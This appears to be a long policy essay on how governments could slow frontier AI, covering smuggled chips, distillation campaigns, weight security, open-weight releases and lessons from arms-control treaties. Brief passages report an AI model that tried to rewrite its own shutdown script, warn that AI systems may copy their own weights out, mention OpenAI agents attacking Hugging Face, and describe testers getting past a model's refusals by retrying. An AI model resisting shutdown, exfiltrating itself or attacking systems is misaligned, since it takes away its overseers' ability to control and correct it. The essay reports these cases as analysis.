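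Under a training cap, the largest hidden cluster matters more than the total number of hidden chips. With strong models, a project no longer needs one large cluster to make progress. Copies of an AI agent can write code and run small experiments on a few chips each, exchanging only results, so all the hidden chips count, however widely they are scattered.

The two formulas for research progress discussed earlier give a rough idea of how much existing chips matter. In Tadepalli's formula, a project with a tenth of the labor and a tenth of the compute moves at a tenth of the pace. In Gan's, a tenth of the compute gives about a third of the pace. OpenAI is a reasonable basis for comparison. In 2025 it used about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 870,000, for research and training.

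| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's 2025 research compute | Time to make a year's progress, Gan | Time to make a year's progress, Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9 years | 87 years |
| 100,000 | 11% | 3 years | 9 years |
| 660,000 | 76% | 14 months | 16 months |

*Illustration: a year's progress means what OpenAI would make in 12 months with its late-2025 compute. The hidden project starts with equally good models and methods, its labor shrinks in step with its chips, and its stock doesn't grow.*

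By either formula, a slowdown could last a few years despite 10,000 hidden chips, but not despite a hidden stock as large as Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling. The assumption of equally good models favors the cheater, who would need to steal them or find an open-weight model nearly as good. OpenAI also has more compute now than it did in 2025, so the same hidden stock would be a smaller share of it. But the cheater might buy more chips during the slowdown.

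Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors selling smuggled chips on online marketplaces in 2024, so Chinese police could probably trace many of the chips if Beijing wanted to declare them. American inspectors would have a much harder time tracing them without Beijing's help.

The later a slowdown starts, the fewer missing chips governments can tolerate. If only three months of full-speed progress remain before the threshold, a project with 100,000 hidden chips could reach it in about nine months by Gan's formula, or a little over two years by Tadepalli's. Under MIRI's timetable, inspectors would still be looking for the smallest clusters two years after the agreement began.

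## Model weights and methods that have already spread

Hidden chips are most useful to someone who already has a strong model to run on them. A project can get a strong model without spending as much as the leading developers. It can download published weights, steal unpublished ones, distill a commercially available model, or rebuild a model using methods learned from papers and new employees.

Whoever copies the weights gets the whole model at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes. The developer can revoke a license or ask websites to delete their copies, but a copy on a private computer keeps working without contacting the developer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found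 the safeguards inside one published model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, easy to get past. The model refused some hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by trying a few more times.

Distillation copies only part of a model's ability, but it doesn't require a break-in. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. Larger distilled models perform better. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A country short of chips gains less from distillation because it can't train and run the larger models.

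Methods spread more slowly than weights, but they are harder to restrict. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Just knowing that an idea works lets a rival commit people and chips to it with less risk. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release, though, might need three months to train a model with it.

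### How far behind the followers are

In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

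It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months in October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is longer than AISI's, which might mean that open models are taking longer to match that jump, or only that the two organizations use different tests.

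| Models | Skills | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Chinese, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese and open-weight, past trend | General | About 8 months |

*The July figure comes from AISI, the last row from IFP and the others from Epoch AI.*

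Open-weight models look closer to the frontier on average than Chinese models do, even though the leading open models are mostly Chinese. This is partly because the two averages cover different periods.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model four months behind has 46% of the leader's time horizon, and one eight months behind has 21%. If progress speeds up, a follower with the same lag can still fall further behind in ability. Benchmark scores may also overstate the ability of distilled models, which developers sometimes tune to do well on particular tests. CAISI, the US government's model-testing office, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

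### How long one country can slow down alone

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project starts from a similar lead but estimates about a year, because it assumes that an American halt would also slow the Chinese companies that copy American models and methods.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, both sides normally move at the same pace, and a share k of the follower's progress depends on the leader continuing to advance. The delay the leader can afford before the follower draws level is

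delay = L / (1 − k)

If k is zero, the follower keeps its full speed and the leader can delay by the length of its lead. If k is one half, a halt by the leader halves the follower's speed, so the leader can delay for twice as long. A milder slowdown allows the same total delay, since it uses up the lead more gradually but also adds less delay each month.

| Lead | No dependence (k = 0) | k = 1/3 | k = 1/2 | k = 2/3 |
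|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

*Illustration: the delay one country can afford before a rival draws level.*

MIRI's figure of six months is consistent with a six-month lead and no dependence (k = 0). The AI Futures Project's figure of one year requires k to be between one third (for an eight-month lead) and two thirds (for a four-month lead).

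Developers behind the US probably depend to some extent on distilling US models. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the US lead, though the industry has an interest in a high figure. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a good part, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of compute.

But followers could keep distilling the American models already on sale and using methods that had already leaked, so they would feel the full loss only as they got close to the frontier. A year therefore looks optimistic unless American companies also do much more to prevent copying. However, these lags compare released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones that outsiders can't distill, so the real lead may be longer.

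The United States could also try to extend its lead before using it to slow down. IFP estimates that American companies have about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that tighter export controls could raise this to well over a hundred times, adding several months to the lead. If there were also effective measures against distillation, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Building up that lead would take time, which a government starting late may not have.

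If China joined a slowdown, other countries could still catch up. MIRI expects that a US-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did.

### Distillation campaigns, thefts and leaks

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies bought access through resellers who helped them get around regional restrictions, and that some ran large pools of accounts.

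The alleged copying was fast. MiniMax allegedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5, which went on sale on June 9. By July, Moonshot had announced that it would publish K3's weights at the end of the month. That left less than two months for any copying, and Anthropic had Fable 5 switched off for more than two weeks of that time.

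The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the government ordered or coordinated them.

American companies had made similar accusations in February. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could match. That makes it hard to identify someone copying a model by looking at one account alone.

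The agencies advise companies to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. This could slow distillation, but honest customers who use a model heavily could also get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also want companies to share information about suspicious accounts, and IFP recommends protecting companies that do so from antitrust claims.

Thefts and leaks are rarer in the public record. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. In January 2024, someone at a customer of the French company Mistral posted one of Mistral's unreleased models online. In March 2023, Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. None of these cases involved the weights of the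 strongest model of its day, but they show how much damage people with legitimate access can do. Better firewalls alone would not have prevented these cases.

### Security inside AI companies

Stealing the leader's model weights would wipe out its advantage in a day. IFP judges that well-funded state hackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. The highest level on RAND's five-level scale for AI security is meant to withstand the most important operations of the most capable states. IFP says no commercial AI data center is close to that level.

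Money is probably not the main obstacle. RAND estimates that a highly secure data center would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at a larger scale, using hardware already on the market. But this design is for running finished models. Training a frontier model involves far more chips and many researchers who need to work with the model every day.

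Companies have started to treat security as a reason to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced at the start of December that they would slow development to work on alignment and the security of their weights, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved its next pretraining run from November to January to have more time for safeguards.

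The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could leave the United States with a larger lead. If American companies race to superhuman AI with their present security, China might get it almost immediately afterwards. Using a slowdown to secure their systems might preserve the lead when it matters most. This is plausible, but only if the security work gets done, because otherwise spies have more time to steal the same model.

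IFP warns that AI systems may also soon be able to copy their own weights out of a company and run on rented servers. OpenAI could still shut down the agents in its July accident because they were running on its own machines.

### The dispute over open weights

There are good reasons to publish weights. Users can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and count on it not changing or disappearing. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs the weights. Open models are also cheap. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost AISI about $6 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 about $15.

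Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

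Supporters of open weights also say that restrictions would only push users toward foreign models. They are largely right about models no better than the open ones already available. Anyone can download GLM or DeepSeek, so an American ban on similar models would hurt American developers and remove very little danger. The argument doesn't work for a model well ahead of every open one, because users would have no foreign equivalent to switch to. Publishing that model's weights would also give away the American lead.

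DeepSeek now makes a similar distinction. Under a risk policy it published on December 3, approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). According to 刘, a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model in areas such as hacking and biology needs only the usual safety evaluation before DeepSeek publishes its weights. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model also needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek must also document an adequate safety margin.

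DeepSeek will test these models without the filters that run on its own servers, because the filters don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tested by Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them.

DeepSeek's policy is voluntary, and its lower tiers depend on what other developers do. Whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can publish more capable models with only the usual evaluation. DeepSeek promises to withhold any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it makes that judgment itself. The Next Web reports that the White House's reviews, which are also voluntary, do not so far cover open models.

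Developers can also remove some dangers before they publish a model. IFP reports that leaving out a very small part of the training data, such as research on making viruses more dangerous, can produce a model that is weak in that field and just as good at everything else. Someone who has the missing data could still train the model on it and restore the skill.

### What a slowdown can do once a model is out

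A government can still limit the compute that people use to run or retrain a published model, but this works mainly against projects large enough for inspectors to find and does little to stop a single hacker. One long attempt to hack AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, $10,000 pays for about 8,400 attempts. The necessary hardware also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

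Slowing the frontier has more effect on future models than on existing ones, because nobody can steal or distill a model that doesn't exist yet. It also gives defenders longer to prepare for future models. For existing models, defenders have only the time it takes followers to catch up.

IFP has estimated how soon the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview will spread to other models. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and Chinese and open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about eight months, so IFP expected Chinese organizations to be able to use a model of that level widely by the end of the year, whatever limits the United States put on Mythos itself. That left about four months to strengthen defenses when IFP made the estimate, and nearly all of that time has now passed. IFP was less sure that anyone would publish the weights of such a model, which would let anyone who could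 pay for the compute use it.

Defenders' one advantage is that they can find and fix flaws with newer models than most attackers have. IFP estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. If so, the best models will be about three times as capable at hacking by the time a developer eight months behind reaches today's level.

But a fix protects people only after they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. So finding more flaws will not help much unless software companies also get updates to their users faster.

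IFP's larger proposals would take years. One is a three-year national program to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Another would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into a safer programming language before 2030. A one-year slowdown starting now would come too late to delay attacks at the level of Mythos, but it would give these programs another year before stronger models spread.

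Biological defenses would take even longer to build. IFP notes that they depend on factories, stockpiles and systems for detecting new diseases, while attackers mostly lack information and know-how, which AI can increasingly supply.

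## Arms control after the weapons existed

A slowdown that starts now has to deal with chips, models and methods that already exist. Governments have faced a similar problem with weapons. In 1922 they limited battleships that were already afloat, and they later tried to limit missiles, enriched uranium and nerve gas after these had been made. Each time, negotiators had to choose which part of an arsenal to count, find a way to check the count, and accept that the limits would not cover some things.

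### Battleships and their replacements

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships and battlecruisers that they could not comfortably afford. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington on November 12, 1921, by proposing which finished and unfinished ships each navy should scrap. Those three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty less than three months later.

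Counting unfinished ships, the United States, Britain and Japan each gave up more tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) under the treaty than they kept. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) names every capital ship that each navy could keep.

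Construction stopped quickly, with the US Navy suspending work on its unfinished ships two days after the signing. Disposing of finished ships took much longer because the deadlines ran from the day the treaty came into force, August 17, 1923. From that date, navies had six months to make each ship useless for war by removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either its side armor or its engines, and 18 months to finish scrapping it, so some ships could legally survive until three years after the signing. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments told each other about new ships and relied on battleships taking years to build in shipyards that many people could see.

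The treaty also let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) explains that navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly begun to use their carrier allowances, which encouraged them to build carriers. Nineteen years after the treaty, the *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

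The treaty left a bigger gap for cruisers. It limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies treated the maximum as a target, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton, 8-inch-gun cruiser. Talks to limit cruisers failed in 1927. Governments did not agree to limit total tonnage until 1930, when the London Naval Treaty allowed the United States 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Together, these limits allowed more than 40 ships of a type that had hardly existed in 1921.

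Measuring a ship's weight caused trouble because it depends on how much fuel, water and ammunition the ship carries. The delegates had to agree on a standard (Naval Gazing, 2018), and they chose one that excluded fuel. The United States later read a clause about extra armor for existing ships as permission to add 3,000 tons to each of its converted carriers. Japan declared its *Mogami* cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they ended up at around 11,000. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the system, and within a few years the limits had collapsed.

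Arms Control Wonk calls the treaty's ten-year halt to battleship construction a fiction because the competition moved to cruisers and submarines. That seems too harsh, since the governments mainly wanted to save money, and they did. But a cap on AI training has the same weakness, and it is worse because a company can move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning within days, while a navy needed years to design and build a new class of cruiser.

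### Why a missile test ban had to come early

In the late 1960s, engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The warheads are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The United States had stopped adding to its 1,054 long-range land missiles, but MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads on them. President Johnson approved the program in January 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The first flight test was on August 16, 1968.

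The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union began in November 1969. They might have started in the fall of 1968 if Soviet-led troops had not invaded Czechoslovakia. The Nixon administration then took most of 1969 to settle its position, as Kieninger (2016) recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

Either country could probably have checked a ban on flight tests from outside the other's territory. A test missile flies thousands of kilometers, and radar could track its warheads as they separated and headed for different points. Neither military was likely to rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it, so a ban on tests would in practice have blocked deployment. After enough tests, a ban could no longer do that. Deployment itself was harder to check, because a missile in its silo looks the same from a satellite whether it carries one warhead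 or several, and the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors look inside.

Senator Edmund Muskie, in a speech reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Importance of Arms Limitation Negotiations* (1969), proposed that the United States suspend its MIRV tests for six months and resume them only if the Soviet Union began its own. He considered the risk small because the Soviet Union could not build a large missile defense in six months. There was little time left, since by June 1969 the United States had already flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the following year.

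The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary, and they wanted inspections on Soviet territory. A moratorium also posed a technical problem, because the Soviet Union was testing a missile that released three warheads, and American analysts disagreed about whether it could aim them separately. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, proposed freezing both sides' weapons where they were. Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviets, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted it.

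The first SALT agreement, signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* says it limited neither warheads nor the modernization of existing missiles. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, expected the United States to keep its lead in warheads, which one White House estimate put at 5,900 to 3,700, but the lead did not last. In 1969 the US arms control agency had predicted that the Soviet Union could have eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. But the Soviet Union began deploying multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year. Because one such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, both countries now had more reason to strike first in a crisis.

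A large AI training run is the nearest equivalent to a missile test, because inspectors may notice the run but can't track every copy of the finished model. A government can limit a new capability most easily before the run. For models that already exist, it is in the same position as the arms control negotiators of 1972, who were dealing with weapons that had already been built.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, set rules for counting warheads without seeing them. If either country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Launchers followed a similar rule, so the Soviet Union had to count some silos in Ukraine that held single-warhead missiles but looked like those built for newer multiple-warhead missiles. Each side could have up to 1,200 multiple-warhead ballistic missiles, which was more than either had at the time (1,046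 for the United States and 752 for the Soviet Union). Both could therefore keep adding missiles, but the counting rules made the buildup measurable. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, though both countries largely followed it for several years.

An AI agreement could borrow this idea by counting every data center with the fast internal connections needed for a large training run as a training site, whatever its owner declared. The rule would also cover many data centers that only serve customers, but their owners could get an exemption by changing the connections in a way that inspectors could confirm. Negotiators would not need to know what each chip was doing. The rule would be less useful against research that AI agents carry out on scattered chips.

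### Inspectors at missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of deployed weapons. It covered American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20s that had begun appearing in 1976. Formal talks opened in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, when American missiles arrived in Europe, and the talks resumed in 1985. The breakthrough came in February 1987, when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped making a missile deal conditional on limits on American missile defenses.

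Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987. The United States set up an inspection agency in January and trained its staff before inspections began. The treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and inspectors began arriving at missile bases on July 1, less than seven months after the signing. By the end of August they had checked the sites that both countries had declared. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

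A complete ban made inspection simpler, because even one forbidden missile was a violation after the deadline. The hardest case was a factory in Votkinsk that still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, part of which closely resembled part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived outside the factory gate for 13 years and could X-ray large containers as they left. A similar arrangement might help where a data center switches between permitted and forbidden work, but chips can change tasks without anything passing through a gate where inspectors could check it.

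Both countries also protected their secrets. The United States had asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites at any time, but reconsidered when it seemed the Soviet Union might accept, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in America. The final treaty limited inspections to declared sites and the agreed factories. Inspections of AI laboratories would also risk exposing secrets.

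The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each country remove and keep the nuclear devices from its warheads. It also did not bind China, which could build as many medium-range missiles as it liked. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

### Lengthening the time to a bomb

The 2015 agreement with Iran accepted that the country already knew how to enrich uranium and aimed to keep it about a year away from having enough for a bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share to a few percent for power plants or about 90% for a weapon. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units, and a country's breakout time is roughly

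breakout time = separative work still to do / separative work per month

The agreement limited both Iran's centrifuges and its enriched uranium. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, of which roughly 10,000 were running, and could keep 5,060 of the oldest type in use. It had about 10 tonnes of low-enriched material, and could keep only 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into the centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67%. The US government estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to about 12.

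| Material that Iran starts with | Separative work left for one bomb | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| 300 kg of 3.67% gas, then natural uranium | 4,400 units | 12 months |
| Unlimited 3.67% uranium | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| Unlimited 60% uranium | 60 units | 5 days |

*Illustration: a bomb needs 28 kg of 90% uranium, each centrifuge does 0.9 units of work a year, and rearranging the centrifuges takes no time.*

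The table shows why the limit on the enriched uranium stockpile mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. Uranium enriched to 60% has already undergone nearly 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

An interim deal in November 2013 gave negotiators time to work out these limits. Iran stopped its most worrying enrichment in January 2014 in return for modest relief from sanctions. The full agreement followed in July 2015, and Iran then spent six months dismantling equipment and shipping about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. International inspectors then gained daily access to enrichment sites and could monitor the production of centrifuge parts. A temporary stop to AI training could likewise keep the situation from changing while governments negotiated more precise limits.

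The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it ended the extra inspections and started enriching to 60%, and in 2022 it removed monitoring cameras. By June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated Iran's stock at 441 kilograms of 60% uranium. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

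In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and that inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. As of November 2026, the agency didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and it hadn't been able to verify the highly enriched uranium since the strikes. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran refuses to discuss renewed monitoring while it is under threat of attack. Outsiders therefore no longer know either quantity in the breakout formula with any confidence.

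Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. Either approach prevents a government from stalling forever without consequences, but neither reveals where the uranium is.

Breakout time is a useful goal for an AI agreement as well. If governments allow each other to keep chips, the time between breaking the rules and having a dangerous model must be longer than the time it takes to notice the violation and respond. If all the chips keep running for customers during a pause, a country that breaks the agreement can resume research almost at once. Its breakout time is then about as long as it would have needed to build a dangerous model had the pause never begun. Starting late shortens that time, much as Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium did, because most of the work has already gone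 into existing models. Governments could lengthen it by switching chips off and taking apart the connections between them, which would take time to rebuild.

The enrichment work needed for a uranium bomb stays the same from year to year, which helps negotiators, whereas the computing needed to train an AI model of a given capability falls as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, governments would have to remove two thirds of the remaining chips every year to keep breakout time constant, unless they restricted research into better methods.

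### Chemical weapons that Syria did not declare

Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons faster than any other country in these cases gave up its arsenal. On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian forces. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria disarm instead. American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan on September 14, after three days of talks in Geneva. Inspectors arrived in Damascus on October 1. By early November, Syria had disabled its declared production equipment, and in June 2014 the last declared chemicals left the country by ship.

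The threat of force explains much of this speed, but it also helped that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already existed. It had been inspecting chemical weapons and overseeing their destruction since 1997, so it had trained staff and a rulebook. Governments that wanted to place inspectors in data centers within weeks would first have to set up an organization, train its staff and write its rules.

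Syria's declaration was incomplete, although it looked plausible because it listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, somewhat more than the 1,000 tonnes that American and Russian officials had estimated. Over the next decade, inspectors raised 26 issues about it and resolved only seven. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. They also dropped chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that a country may keep it legally as long as it doesn't intend to use it as a weapon.

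The rest of Syria's chemical weapons program began to emerge only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new leadership found remnants of the secret program in May 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). It later found another production facility and a chemical for making nerve agents that inspectors had not known about. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) describes the weapons now awaiting destruction as previously undeclared.

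A government that asked another to declare its AI chips could run into the same problem. A declared total that matches outside estimates is weak evidence that nothing is missing, especially when the highest estimate is twice the lowest. Syria kept part of its weapons program hidden for 13 years while inspectors looked for it, until a change of government exposed it.

### Could any of these timetables work for AI?

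In most of these cases, political agreement took longer than the first physical steps.

| Agreement | From first formal talks to a deal | From the deal to the first major step |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 3 months | 2 days to stop construction, up to 24 months to disable ships |
| SALT I, 1972 | 30 months | None needed, as satellites were already watching |
| INF, 1987 | 6 years | 7 months to the first inspections |
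| Iran, 2015 | 21 months | 6 months to remove stock and machines |
| Syria, 2013 | 3 days | 17 days to the first inspectors |

If the AI threshold were 12 months away, only two of these timetables, Syria's and the Washington treaty's for stopping construction, would leave room for a useful slowdown. The treaty's example suggests that an AI agreement should halt new training on the day of signature and deal with existing chips later.

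Syria is a poor model for the politics. The United States could threaten a weak country with air strikes at little risk to itself, but it can't threaten China in the same way. A shared scare is more likely to bring quick cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than ten months after the Cuban crisis. Taking that long would still use up most of a 12-month budget, and governments can't plan on a survivable crisis that is frightening enough to change minds.

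The biggest difference between AI and the weapons in these cases is that AI models are software and can be copied. INF inspectors who watched a missile burn knew there was one fewer in the world, but inspectors who watched a company delete a model's weights would know only that one copy was gone. A country could also hand over its models and keep copies, which Iran could not do with the uranium it shipped to Russia. An agreement on AI therefore has to rely mainly on controlling chips, even when the danger comes from models that already exist.

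A country could also gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a missile treaty. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden medium-range missiles would have changed little. A hidden AI project might produce a decisive lead, so AI agreements may need tighter verification than missile treaties.

Some scholars think the comparison with weapons is misleading. In *The frame problem* (2019), Heather Roff objects to talk of an AI arms race because AI is a technology with many uses, not a weapon. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, reject the nuclear model for governing AI. Nuclear inspectors track a few rare materials that they can weigh and sample, but there is no equivalent way to measure how dangerous a model is.

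*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that a technology's resistance to arms control depends on whether inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspectors have to see so much to catch a violation that they also learn a great deal unrelated to it. Both factors make battleships easier to control, since they have no civilian use and sit in harbors. AI is hard to control because the same chips can run a hospital's software, a military system or a forbidden experiment.

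Scher and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them. The nuclear comparison holds up fairly well here, since chips, like centrifuges, are hard to make and can be counted. But Scher and colleagues also expect that verification will at first require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, the kind of exposure Vaynman and Volpe expect rivals to refuse. The skeptics are right about models and methods, but for chips their objection is mainly a reason to prefer rules that inspectors can check without learning what the chips compute, such as a requirement to switch them off.

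Because AI advances quickly, any mistake in the first agreement is harder to repair. Governments took eight years to fix the omission of cruisers from naval limits, and seven to agree on a rule for counting multiple warheads, which had been unlimited. The Soviet Union deployed multiple-warhead missiles about six years after the first American test, while rivals of the leading AI developers now catch up within months. An AI agreement that left out something as important as cruisers or warheads would probably fail before negotiators could meet again to fix it, unless it gave a technical body the power to change the limits without a new treaty.

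## Emergency regulation of products and research

A national regulator can move faster than treaty negotiators because it doesn't need a rival government's consent. US agencies have used existing emergency powers to ground an airliner, stop funding certain virus experiments, and ban a type of stock trade and a family of drugs. All four orders took effect within months, some within days, but they ended differently.

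| Order | Time to first effect | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash, 135 after the first | None set | 20 months |
| Virus funding pause, 2014 | About 4 months after the first reports of laboratory accidents | Under a year | 38 months |
| Short-selling ban, 2008 | 4 days after Lehman Brothers failed | 2 weeks | 20 days |
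| Ban on fentanyl variants, 2018 | 39 days after formal notice | 2 years | Permanent since 2025 |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

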